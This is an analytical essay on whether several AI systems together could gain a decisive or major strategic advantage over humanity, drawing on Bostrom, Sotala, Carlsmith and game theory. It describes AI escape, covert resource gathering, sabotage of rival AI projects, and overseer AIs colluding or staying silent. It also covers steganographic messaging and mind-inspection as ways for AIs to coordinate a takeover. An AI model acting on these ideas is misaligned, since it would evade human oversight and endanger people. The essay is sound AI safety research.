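# Decisive and major strategic advantage when several AI systems hold it together

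## The two thresholds and where they come from

In research on AI risk, a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A *major strategic advantage* (MSA) is a lead large enough for its holder to cause a global catastrophe, even if the holder never rules anything. The holder might be an AI system, or a company or state that controls one. Both terms came from thinking about scenarios in which one AI system or project pulls far ahead of the rest. They fit less well when many systems of roughly equal strength operate in the same economy. If none of them could dominate anything alone, it is unclear whether the group could hold either advantage, or whether anyone has to hold one for humans to lose control.

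### Domination

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the first explicit definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Kaj Sotala quotes it in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, an AI has a DSA if its technology and other advantages are enough to give it "complete world domination". Sotala added the reference to an AI. Bostrom's chapter is about rival projects to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in practically every field of thought), and the holder he has in mind there is whichever project gets ahead.

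A DSA is an ability, so an AI could have one and never use it. It is also relative to the opposition. A short encyclopedia entry, the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 and might not be enough today. According to the same entry, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, perhaps as high as safety from every attack that anyone could mount now or later. It seems to follow that an AI which could subdue a world of humans might fail in a world full of other strong AI systems, unless those systems stood aside or joined in. (Some later authors use "DSA" for the power to disempower all humans, which is a different test once other AI systems are around.)

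A DSA makes a *singleton* possible. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) had already defined this term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent internal and external threats to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A project with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton by using that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. States could also create one by agreement, for example after a war with weapons of mass destruction, without anyone having held a DSA first.

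Bostrom uses "single agency" loosely, to cover much more than a single mind. He counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no one can threaten as singletons. He even counts cases with no government at all. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in his sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if its followers favoured one another and enough agents obeyed it and could police one another. Outsiders would then gain by joining, and the code would spread until it covered everybody. So as early as 2005 Bostrom allowed that the outcome could be a top power made up of a great many agents, but his 2014 definition of the advantage still has one holder.

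In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome *unipolar* if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and contrast it with a future that has several. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to chapter 11 of Bostrom's book, describes a *multipolar* scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. That could mean that power stays divided, or that several AI systems take over jointly and run things by agreement. If the agreement bound them tightly enough, the joint takeover would be multipolar by a count of AI systems but a singleton by a count of decision-making agencies. The guide adds that forecasting a multipolar world requires information about how the agents interact, which isn't needed to analyse a singleton.

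### Catastrophe without domination

Sotala added the second threshold in 2018, while working for the Foundational Research Institute. His main concern was the form that arguments about AI risk tend to take. He argued that the routes to disaster are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several could happen and any one would be bad enough. He was replying to critics who tended to treat the danger as a single chain of events, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence, the AI becomes superintelligent, it escapes, and it takes over the world. On that view, ruling out any one step removes the worry. His full treatment is Sotala (2019), *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter in a collection that Roman Yampolskiy edited.

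One assumption in the argument was that an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Sotala thought this assumption was stronger than the argument needed. His chapter, also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), gives a counterexample in which an AI attacks to destroy human civilisation. All or much of humanity dies, but the AI perishes too. Because the AI does not survive to dominate anything, the case does not count as a DSA under Bostrom's definition, though it is hard to deny that it is a catastrophe.

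Sotala therefore defined an MSA as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He took his threshold for "catastrophic" from earlier work by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković: serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

The word "major" is slightly misleading because it suggests a lesser version of a decisive advantage. An advantage is decisive because of what its holder gains, whereas a major strategic advantage (MSA) is defined by what everyone else stands to lose. An MSA covers everything from ten million deaths to extinction, while domination could in principle happen without bloodshed. Whoever can dominate the world can presumably also wreck it, so it is fair to treat the MSA as the lower threshold. But an AI that reaches only the lower threshold could still leave humans worse off than one that reaches both.

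Some humans have long met the lower threshold. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. In the chapter he adds that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity, and that the Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. None of these weapons gave anyone control of the world. Sotala argues that they have not yet caused destruction on that scale because of the values of the people in key positions, since using them requires no superhuman ability.

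The gap between the two thresholds can be very wide. In 1920 Adolf Hitler commanded a tiny share of the world's wealth, labour and other resources. Twenty years later he held an MSA, and his actions led to far more than ten million deaths. He never held a DSA, and a coalition of other powers destroyed his state. An actor may well need a substantial share of world output or computing power before it can gain a DSA, but it can start with far less and still gain an MSA. The example is limited because Hitler's share was no longer tiny by 1940, when he had the German state, its army and much of a continent. He had them because millions of people cooperated with him, so calling the advantage "his" is shorthand.

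Sotala argues against planning around the DSA alone. He grants that defences that hold against an AI capable of world domination should most likely hold against a weaker one as well. But a reader who finds domination wildly improbable may conclude that there is nothing to defend against, and some defences might keep an AI from gaining a DSA while still leaving it room to gain an MSA. He considers an MSA much more likely than a DSA.

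He also thinks the lesser disaster could lead to the greater one through *global turbulence*, a term he takes from Bostrom and co-authors for a situation in which existing institutions are challenged and coordination and long-term planning get harder. Suppose an AI kills tens of millions of people before the authorities shut it down. In the disorder that follows, another AI project gets out of control and fails much more badly, perhaps with its AI gaining a DSA. A catastrophic risk has then become an existential one, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future. This is a conjecture about how institutions behave under stress, and disaster sometimes produces more coordination instead. Bostrom, writing about singletons, observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars.

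### Sotala's grid and his four scenarios

Sotala sorts scenarios along five dimensions to show how many routes there are. One is the level of advantage, decisive or major. Another is the capability threshold for non-cooperation, meaning how capable an AI has to be before it turns on humans. This threshold can be anywhere from very low to very high, depending on the AI's goals and situation.

The source of the AI's capability is the category with the most entries. In an *individual takeoff*, a single AI becomes vastly more capable than humanity. This could happen through a hardware overhang, where someone finds the right algorithm when cheap computers are already plentiful and can run thousands or millions of copies. It could also happen through a speed explosion, in which machines design ever faster machines, or an intelligence explosion, in which they design ever smarter ones. In a *collective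 takeoff*, a community of AIs outgrows humanity by trading and sharing insights. An AI might also have just a few *crucial capabilities*, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, that are strong enough to overcome the world's defences in those areas, and be unremarkable at everything else. Or power might shift to AI systems gradually, as people automate one function after another.

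An AI can become autonomous by escaping, either by manipulating people or by exploiting a technical weakness. Its makers can also release it for profit, under competitive pressure, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it. Even an AI that stays formally confined and only gives advice can be in control, if nobody dares to ignore that advice.

The last dimension is the number of AIs, one or several. It goes back to Sotala's 2016 blog post *AI risk model*, where he wrote that his previous posts had assumed a single AI and that there was no reason to consider only that case. The chapter counts sets of goals rather than machines, so copies of one AI with the same goals count as one AI, as do the specialised workers that an AI builds to serve its own ends.

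Sotala fills in the grid with four example scenarios.

| Scenario | Advantage | Threshold for turning on humans | Source of capability | Route to autonomy | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
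| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but effectively in control | One |

In the classic takeover, an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, improves itself, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and then strikes. In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows the recommendations of a strategic adviser AI, grows too powerful for society to stop, and becomes the dominant world power, helped by code the AI wrote to secretly sabotage everyone else's AI projects. The grid lists this as a one-AI scenario, although the AI depends on the company to succeed. In the wars of the desperate AIs, many developers build many unaligned prototypes. Each prototype turns on humanity early, despite poor odds, because it expects another prototype to do better if it waits. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the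 gradual takeover, corporations, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI systems until everybody depends on them.

Both scenarios labeled "decisive" involve one AI, and both labeled "major" involve several. The "major" label fits the desperate AIs, since people eventually contain them. The gradual takeover is harder to classify. By the end of it, the AIs make all the decisions, and people let them because so much depends on them and because the results are, for the time being, very good. That sounds much closer to domination than to a disaster with a death toll, and Sotala's sketch of it mentions no deaths. His earlier *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the forerunner of the chapter, listed the gradual shift of power among four ways in which AIs could gain a *decisive* advantage over humanity.

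Two remarks in the chapter might explain the later label. Sotala writes that if several AIs received some power, too little for a DSA, they could still reach an MSA. This is true, but it applies only if their power falls short of a DSA, and in the gradual takeover the AIs receive much more than "some" power. He also writes that a world with several AIs might come about if several developers learn to build them at around the same time and none of the AIs gains a DSA. This description assumes that no AI could dominate the world by itself, but it leaves open what the AIs could do together.

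Elsewhere Sotala says outright that a community of AIs could achieve a DSA collectively even if no single member could, once the community could do everything that humans had been able to do. He sets out this collective takeoff in the chapter and in a blog post in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala 2017), starting from an argument by the technologist J. Storrs Hall. Hall argues that a self-improving AI competes with a whole economy that is also improving, so it does best to work on what it is good at and buy the rest. AIs think faster than people and can exchange insights faster with one another than with people, so they gain most by trading among themselves. As an illustration, Hall imagines an AI economy that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

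None of the four examples uses the collective takeoff. Sotala's examples pair "decisive" with one AI and "major" with several, but he offers no argument for this pairing. His grid also allows "decisive" to be combined with "several", though it doesn't specify what the AIs would have to be able to do together or whether they would have to intend to do it.

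## When an advantage belongs to a group

Bostrom's phrase "complete world domination" combines several conditions. There was little reason to separate them for a single AI, which would usually meet all of them or none. A group can meet some and not others, so whether several AI systems can hold a decisive advantage depends on which conditions are required.

### What "decisive" can demand

A group of AI systems might be unbeatable and still not get its way, because its members could want different things. Definitions of decisive strategic advantage (DSA) differ on whether the holder must be unbeatable or able to get its way. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) tightens Bostrom's definition by requiring effective countermeasures against every move the holder's opponents could make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how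 the United States could reassure its rivals, uses "DSA" for the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. It adds that a state would also have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, so a country that could win a world war only by losing its own cities would not qualify.

A DSA is relative to the opposition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI that would be decisive against today's systems may not be decisive against competitors only slightly behind. An AI system that joins a coalition adds its strength to the group and also leaves the opposition. Several close competitors could therefore gain a DSA by joining forces, without any of them becoming more capable.

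Patell and Guest set a strict standard by requiring the advantage to last "indefinitely". They relax it elsewhere, when they allow that rivals might expect an American DSA to be temporary because they would catch up or find strength in some other field. With a group, it matters whether we measure how long the coalition holds together or how long its victims stay dominated. If four AI systems seized power together and fell out a week later, their joint domination would have lasted a week, but humans would not necessarily get anything back. It is also less clear what counts as survival for a group, since a coalition could lose half its members in a war while the other half stayed in power.

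A project with a leadership can hold a DSA without using it, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, thinks a well-meaning project might do this. In a loose collection of AI systems, each system can decide only its own actions. If none of them can count on the others, it is hard to say who holds the DSA at all.

### From ruling the world to disempowering humans

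Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) moved the test from what the AI gains to what humans lose. The report, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a six-step argument for existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would get them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power. In the fifth step, some of these systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and this scales "in aggregate" until nearly all humans have permanently lost their power. Carlsmith states that one AI system or many could cause this. He put the probability that the whole argument holds at about 5% in 2021 and over 10% a year later, and both figures cover the two cases together.

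Carlsmith compares humans living among advanced AI systems to chimpanzees living among humans. No single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. He thinks the human position would be similarly tenuous if basically all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. He also warns against relying too heavily on the comparison. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but don't control the fate of mice. And unlike chimpanzees, who had no part in designing humans, humans can shape the AI systems they build.

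A group with no ruler can pass Carlsmith's test and fail Bostrom's. Suppose four AI systems push people out of every position of influence and then spend the next century competing with one another. Humans have lost power, but no single system dominates the world, and the four don't dominate it together unless some agreement binds them. A government that used obedient AI to rule the world would pass Bostrom's test and fail Carlsmith's, because some humans would still be in charge. Sotala's AI that destroys civilisation and perishes too would pass Carlsmith's test if it left no survivors, even though it dominates nothing.

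Carlsmith also briefly discusses a middle ground, in which humans share power with an AI system. Humans might do this if the system had made so many backup copies that they could only get rid of it by shutting down the internet, or if it controlled weapons that made fighting it too dangerous. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and would keep getting opportunities to do so.

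In later work he divided DSAs over humanity into four types.

| Type of DSA | What has to be true | What it takes for humans to lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents would succeed if they coordinated a takeover, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, together |
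| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents sought it within a fairly short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that period |
| Long-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents sought it within a fairly long period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that period |

The unilateral type rules out help only from other AI agents, so an AI that needs human accomplices can still have it. The coordination type has two requirements, and strength alone meets only the first. He admits that "DSA" is a stretch for the correlation types, because AI systems that act separately are not carrying out a strategy. He also expects coordination DSAs to be harder to prevent than unilateral ones, because the AI systems that keep one another in check could also combine.

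### A game with five players

A *simple game* is a standard way in game theory to describe which groups can get what they want. It has a set of players and a rule that sorts every possible coalition S into winning, v(S) = 1, or losing, v(S) = 0. A winning coalition that gains a member must still win. *The topology of simple games* (2025) traces the idea to Shapley in 1962, with a narrower version in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Simple games are usually applied to votes on whether to change the status quo, which in this report is human control.

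A *minimal winning coalition* is one that wins but would lose if any member left. A player is *critical* to a winning coalition if the coalition loses without that player. In a *weighted* game, each player has a numerical weight, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota.

In an invented example, humans act as one player with a weight of 44, and four AI systems have 14 each, for a total of 100. The weights stand for everything that would matter in a struggle, such as computing power, money, weapons and influence. A coalition with more than 50 can secure the outcome it wants, so it has a DSA. A coalition with at least 25 can cause a global catastrophe, so it has an MSA. The last column of the table shows what happens if the human share shrinks until all five players have 20.

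| Coalition | Humans 44, each AI 14 | All five players 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 14: neither | 20: neither |
| Two AIs | 28: MSA | 40: MSA |
| Three AIs | 42: MSA | 60: DSA |
| Four AIs | 56: DSA | 80: DSA |
| Humans alone | 44: MSA | 20: neither |
| Humans and one AI | 58: DSA | 40: MSA |
| Humans and two AIs | 72: DSA | 60: DSA |

When humans have 44, the only AI coalition that can beat them is all four AIs together, so every member is critical. If one AI changes sides, the balance goes from 56 against 44 to 42 against 58, and the humans are safe. When everyone has 20, any three AIs can win. A plot of four still succeeds with one defector, by 60 against 40, but fails with two. One defection would stop a plot of exactly three. This second case is a majority vote among five. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) uses it to illustrate minimal winning coalitions, which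 here are those with exactly three members.

No single AI comes close to dominance in either version. Between the two, each AI's weight rises by only 6, while the humans' weight falls by 24. With four equal AIs, any three can win without the humans once the human share drops below a third, because three quarters of the rest is then more than half the total weight. Two of the four can't win by themselves as long as humans have any weight.

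A single defector can save everyone largely because there are few players. If a hundred equal AIs shared the 56 points, a plot involving all of them would survive ten refusals and fail at the eleventh. If they shared 80 points, it would survive 37. Humans would then be relying on a sizeable minority of AIs to refuse, rather than on one loyal AI.

The DSA and the MSA also differ in how many groups can hold them at once. A simple game is *proper* if the players outside a winning coalition always lose. The takeover game is proper, since two separate groups can't both have more than half of the total weight. The catastrophe game isn't proper, because separate groups can each be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. With the original weights, two of the AIs together have 28, the other two together have 28 and the humans have 44, so all three groups could do it. The nuclear powers have been in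 roughly this position for decades.

Size is a poor guide to influence in weighted voting games. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) has an example with four players, whose weights are 47, 46, 5 and 2, and a quota of 51. Any two of the three largest players can win together, so the player with 5 has as much influence as the player with 47. The player with 2 never changes whether a coalition wins. People who watched only the largest AI systems could easily overlook a small one whose support would give a group the advantage.

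### What the weights leave out

A simple game leaves out timing. Three AIs with a combined 42 points lose to humans and a loyal AI with a combined 58, but they might win if they struck before the other side knew there was a fight. A simple game also counts a neutral AI as an opponent, because a winning coalition has to be able to win whatever everyone else does. In practice, if the fourth AI stayed neutral, the three AIs would have 42 points against the humans' 44, and either side might win.

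Kokotajlo's method of comparing the military strength of states and alliances handles uncertainty better. He uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which the usual formula converts to a roughly 15% chance of winning. A coalition of AIs with a 15% chance might well take it if it expected its position to get worse.

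Adding up weights also assumes that abilities are interchangeable. Suppose two AIs can break into computer systems, two others can control large numbers of robots, and causing a catastrophe requires one of each kind. No set of weights fits this case. If the four AIs are split into two pairs, each with one hacker and one robot controller, both pairs must reach the quota, so the four weights must add up to at least twice the quota. But the two hackers must fall short together, and so must the two robot controllers, so the four weights must add up to less than twice the quota. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) notes that not every simple game is weighted. A simple game that isn't weighted can always be written as several weighted games that a coalition has to win at once, in this case one for hacking and one for robots. Preventing these four AIs from causing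 a catastrophe could therefore involve concentrating on one skill rather than on their total weight.

Adding members to a coalition may sometimes weaken it. Carlsmith lists secrecy among the factors that decide whether an AI's bid for power succeeds, and each new member of a plot could reveal it. Takahashi adds a physical limit on what extra copies can contribute, since computers that must agree on a decision across a distance can't respond faster than their communications allow. He also expects overwhelming superiority to require an enormous lead in computing power, because many prediction problems get harder much faster than they get bigger.

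### Who counts as one player

The example depends heavily on treating each AI as one player and all of humanity as another. Carlsmith counts nations, corporations and even parent-teacher organisations as human, because people are a central part of them. For AI systems, he later suggested a rough two-part criterion, under which separate instances are one agent if they share a lineage, meaning a causal history, and work towards the same impartially specified consequences in the world. "Impartially specified" means that the goal doesn't mention the particular instance that has it.

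If the four AIs with 14 points each are copies of one model and all want the same future for the world, they are a single agent with 56 points. Their DSA is unilateral, and there is nobody to defect. If each copy instead cares about what happens to itself, there are four agents with conflicting interests, and humans can hope that one of them will accept a better offer. The software could be almost identical in the two cases, and counting the data centres that run the model would not reveal which case it was.

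Successive versions of a model count as one agent as long as each update preserves the model's goals. A new system that an old one has trained to share its goals also counts as the same agent. Retraining that changes the goals creates a new agent. Small changes are hard to classify, because each of ten versions might differ too little from the one before to matter, while the tenth has quite different goals from the first.

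Systems from different laboratories are separate agents under this criterion, even if their goals are similar. Sotala's rule, which counts sets of goals, would treat them as one AI if their goals were the same. The same takeover could therefore be unilateral under one rule and coordinated under the other. The risk to humans doesn't depend on the label, but the lineage condition still seems useful. Two systems that know they want exactly the same thing have no reason to betray each other, and copies have much better grounds than unrelated systems for thinking that they share goals.

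Mixed groups of humans and AIs fit the criterion worst. Carlsmith notes that human abilities constrain human organisations and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a wholly non-human corporation. Many companies could end up in between, with AI systems doing nearly all the work and a human board giving formal approval. Humans can also split into factions. In the first version of the game, three AIs have 42 points and fall short, but a human faction with only 9 points could take the place of the fourth AI and bring the total to 51. If the faction's leaders kept their share of the power afterwards, this would be partly a human coup, but nearly all other humans would be out of power whatever it was called.

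### A coalition as just another project

Another approach is to treat each successful group as one actor. Kokotajlo does this in a post where he argues that even if AI progress looks like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a DSA. One objection is that other countries or companies would unite against the leader. He answers that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because research depends much more on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition can be thought of as just another project, so one project would still have a DSA.

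This preserves his claim about projects, but the claim now depends on what counts as a project. He acknowledges the difficulty and asks whether it would be fair to call the entire world economy a project with a DSA today. He answers "Well, maybe", though this feels much less accurate to him. Almost everyone takes part in the economy, whereas only a few people would control even a broad coalition AI project.

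His doubt suggests that a group counts as a project only if a fairly small number of people or AI systems decide what the whole group does. A treaty organisation with a governing council would qualify, unlike a market. Four AIs that had agreed on a plan would presumably qualify too, even without a leader.

But calling the four AIs one project hides their weak point. When humans have 44 points, the plan collapses if any one of the four refuses, and humans could try to persuade one to do so. A single AI with 56 points doesn't depend on any partner. So it makes sense to call a coalition a project if we only want to know whether the world faces a dominant power, but it is misleading if we want to know how to stop one.

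### Whether humans already hold such an advantage

One objection to counting groups is that it makes the concept empty. A large enough group of humans could surely take over the world today, though no human could do it alone. If the armed forces of all the nuclear powers acted together against everyone else, it is hard to see who could stop them. If that gives them a decisive strategic advantage, then some group has had one for as long as armies have existed, and it is unremarkable that AI systems might have one too.

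Some of the sets that seem to make the point contain too many humans to disempower nearly all of them. Everyone on Earth except the population of Iceland could overpower Iceland, but most of humanity would still be in power afterwards. A set of humans counts only if it excludes almost everyone. Sets of AI systems have no such limit, since all AI systems together could take power from all humans. The soldiers are still a problem, however, because they are a small enough set to count.

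Political philosophers have debated a very similar puzzle. Republicans in the tradition of Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Keith Dowding replied that some coalition of other people could always stop anyone from doing anything, which would make everyone always unfree. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) extends this objection, arguing that citizens strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats this as a case of "cheap domination", where the concept covers so much that it no longer picks out an injustice.

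The best answer so far is that a group's ability to bring about a result takes more than combined strength. Ingham and Lovett (2019) set two conditions in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*. The members must be able to bring about the result if they all play their part, and they must be people who would play their part if each of them cared enough about the result.

A small game shows how a group can meet the first condition and fail the second. Two agents decide at the same time whether to help stop a third person from doing something. Success requires both of them, and helping lowers an agent's payoff by c. If both help, agent i gets v<sub>i</sub> − c, where v<sub>i</sub> is the value it places on success. An agent who helps alone gets −c, and if neither helps, both get zero. In one equilibrium, each agent helps whenever both v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are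 at least c. In another, neither ever helps, however much both want the result, because each correctly expects the other not to help. Ingham and Lovett conclude that the pair has the ability to stop the third person in the first equilibrium and lacks it in the second. They lack it even though the game makes cooperation easy, since each agent knows what the other wants and neither can free-ride.

The armed forces of the nuclear powers are in the second kind of situation. They serve rival governments, and any soldier who proposed a joint takeover would expect the others to refuse or report it. Within one country, an army sometimes does meet both conditions, and then a coup is a real danger. The concept therefore still applies to some groups when the second condition is included. That condition corresponds to the second half of a coordination DSA, the requirement that the AI systems are able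 to coordinate. A simple game covers only the first half. The four AIs with 56 points are a winning coalition whatever they expect of one another, but they hold a coordination DSA only if they could also coordinate.

This answer has a weakness, because expectations can change much faster than weapons or computing power. Simpson points to protesters who come together after some provocation without having agreed on anything beforehand. Frank Lovett later called a group that has solved its coordination problems, or is about to, a *latent team*. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have made no plan, but each can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. A professor facing a class of annoyed students is normally safe, because no student can count on the rest to join in. Sandven (2020) similarly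 rejects the view that a strict possibility of joint action is enough for a group to have power. It is hard to say exactly where a merely possible team becomes a latent one, and harder still for AI systems whose expectations of each other nobody can observe directly.

The answer also leaves out the correlation types, which don't require any ability to coordinate. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) distinguishes three cases. Consumers move prices through the sum of their purchases, without a common purpose. Consumers who organise a boycott act as a team for one limited purpose. A corporation has standing procedures for making decisions and can pursue its aims across many situations. A correlation DSA resembles the first case, since many separate actions add up to something that nobody decided on. It is a fact about how exposed humans are, and it would be odd to call it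 a power that the AI systems have. Saying that such an advantage exists is also uninformative unless there is some reason to expect the actions to coincide. It would be a catastrophe if every driver in the world swerved at the same moment, but nobody worries about it, because nothing would make them all do so.

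## Advantage that depends on coordination

One way to stop an AI system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage is to have other AI systems hold it in check. Carlsmith argues that this could easily leave the systems collectively strong enough to take over.

### From mutual restraint to joint strength

His argument starts with an AI agent, A, that could take over unless other powerful agents, B, C and D, opposed it. Humans and ordinary technology can't stop A by themselves, so they also can't stop A when B, C and D are on its side. The four agents together are therefore strong enough to take over. If they can also coordinate, they have a coordination DSA.

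Carlsmith gives three examples of how humans could come to depend on B, C and D. People may need a superintelligent cybersecurity AI to defend against a superintelligent hacker. They may need another AI agent to supervise an AI assistant whose behaviour they can't understand. A country that faces AI-run armed forces may need AI-run forces of its own. In each case, people limit one agent's power by giving power to another, and a growing share of all power runs through AI agents.

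The agents would have to coordinate more in some of these cases than in others. The overseer might only have to keep quiet, since the people relying on it can't check the assistant's work themselves. A security AI that changed sides could let the hacker in with the access it already has. Opposing armies would find coordination harder, because they would have to reach an agreement across a hostile border while both governments watched for one. But if the opposition of B, C and D is all that keeps A from taking over, they only have to stand aside for A to win.

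A coordination DSA requires both combined strength and the ability to coordinate, and Carlsmith admits that the first doesn't guarantee the second. B, C and D might need private channels to plan with A, which humans might not allow. He thinks blocking coordination might defend against AI that is only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would work against highly superintelligent agents in settings that people can't follow. If development continues unabated, he thinks some set of AI agents will probably have a coordination DSA eventually.

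A group can also become strong enough without any member being as dangerous as A, as the four AIs with 14 points each do in the earlier example. Showing that humans can handle each AI system separately doesn't show that they can handle all of them at once.

### Holding an agent in check without other agents

Carlsmith thinks humans will probably come to need agents like B, C and D, but he lists several things that could do some of their work.

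AI that doesn't pursue goals could scan software for flaws or flag suspicious payments, and it would have no reason to join other AI systems in a plot. But someone has to act on its warnings. If the system it warns about moves faster than people can respond, there will be pressure to let an AI agent respond for them.

Other technology could help if people can check for themselves that it works as intended. For example, software might come with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The proof would not protect against attacks the specification leaves out, such as bribing the operator.

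In some fields, defence may be so much easier than attack that a weak defender can hold off a strong attacker. This would prevent a takeover only if it were true of every field in which success is enough for one, because A could choose where to attack. For example, unbreakable encryption wouldn't stop A from using an engineered pathogen.

Humans can also do some of the work, particularly where it requires physical access to data centres and power supplies. Carlsmith counts whole brain emulations (detailed computer simulations of individual human brains) as human here, though he treats them as a more exotic possibility.

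These measures probably couldn't fully replace B, C and D against a superintelligent A. They would still be worth having, because strength that doesn't depend on AI agents increases the number of agents that must join a takeover for it to succeed.

### What the agents would need

Agents that are strong enough together still have to form a coalition. Each must prefer the joint result to what it has now, expect enough of the others to join, and trust them not to turn on it. They must also be able to communicate, or have a plan so obvious that each can arrive at it alone.

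AIs with different goals can still share an interest. One might want to run as many copies of itself as possible and another might want to prove theorems, and both could gain by dividing up the world's computers. How tempting this is depends partly on how they fare under human control. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that today's law is likely to trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. As a remedy, they propose giving AIs certain legal rights. They describe a conflict between two parties, but with several AIs, rights might not have to satisfy all of them, because a takeover that needs four AIs to cooperate fails if one is content enough to refuse.

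If AIs were used to watch one another while helping humans make a superintelligence safe, they might look hardest for ways to collude just before they finished the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make this argument in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that success would end the AIs' own chances of ever getting the world's resources.

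AI systems might coordinate without any visible contact. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* raises the possibility of steganography, hiding messages in ordinary text or code, for instance through slight changes of wording. The AIs might not need messages if they had a *focal point*, a choice that stands out so clearly that each expects the others to pick it. The same post gives the example of two criminals who know each other so well that they offer the same alibi when questioned separately, without having agreed on one.

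A focal point helps less if the AIs favour different plans. Torges warns in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning each system with its developers wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Bargaining between AIs planning a takeover could fail in the same way, because there may be several deals that all of them would accept, and each may hold out for the one that suits it best.

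AIs' biggest advantage over humans may be their ability to establish trust with one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the building of a new AI to represent them all. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

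These methods require AIs to understand how minds like theirs work far better than anyone does today. An AI could be dangerous before it had that understanding, and until then it would have to judge its partners on cruder evidence. The builders of a joint successor could also try to sabotage it in their own favour. *A common sense case* mentions this risk but treats it as one that superintelligences could manage, much as states sometimes manage to agree on treaties.

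### The decision to join

AIs that all want a takeover might still never attempt one. Suppose four AIs decide at the same moment whether to join, and success requires a certain number of them. An AI that joins a successful takeover gains b. One that joins a failed attempt loses c, because humans shut it down or retrain it. One that stays out gets nothing either way.

| | Enough others join | Too few others join |
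|---|---|---|
| Join | b | −c |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Compared with staying out, an AI that joins gains b if enough others join and loses c if they don't. If p is the probability that enough others join, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is better than staying out when p is greater than c/(b + c). If an AI would lose four times as much from failure as it would gain from success, joining is better only if the AI is more than 80% sure that enough others will join.

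Like Ingham and Lovett's two-agent game, this one has an equilibrium in which every AI joins and, if no AI can succeed alone, another in which none does. An AI that expects the others to stay out will stay out too, because p is zero and it would only lose c by joining. Unpopular governments sometimes survive for much the same reason, because each opponent expects the others not to act.

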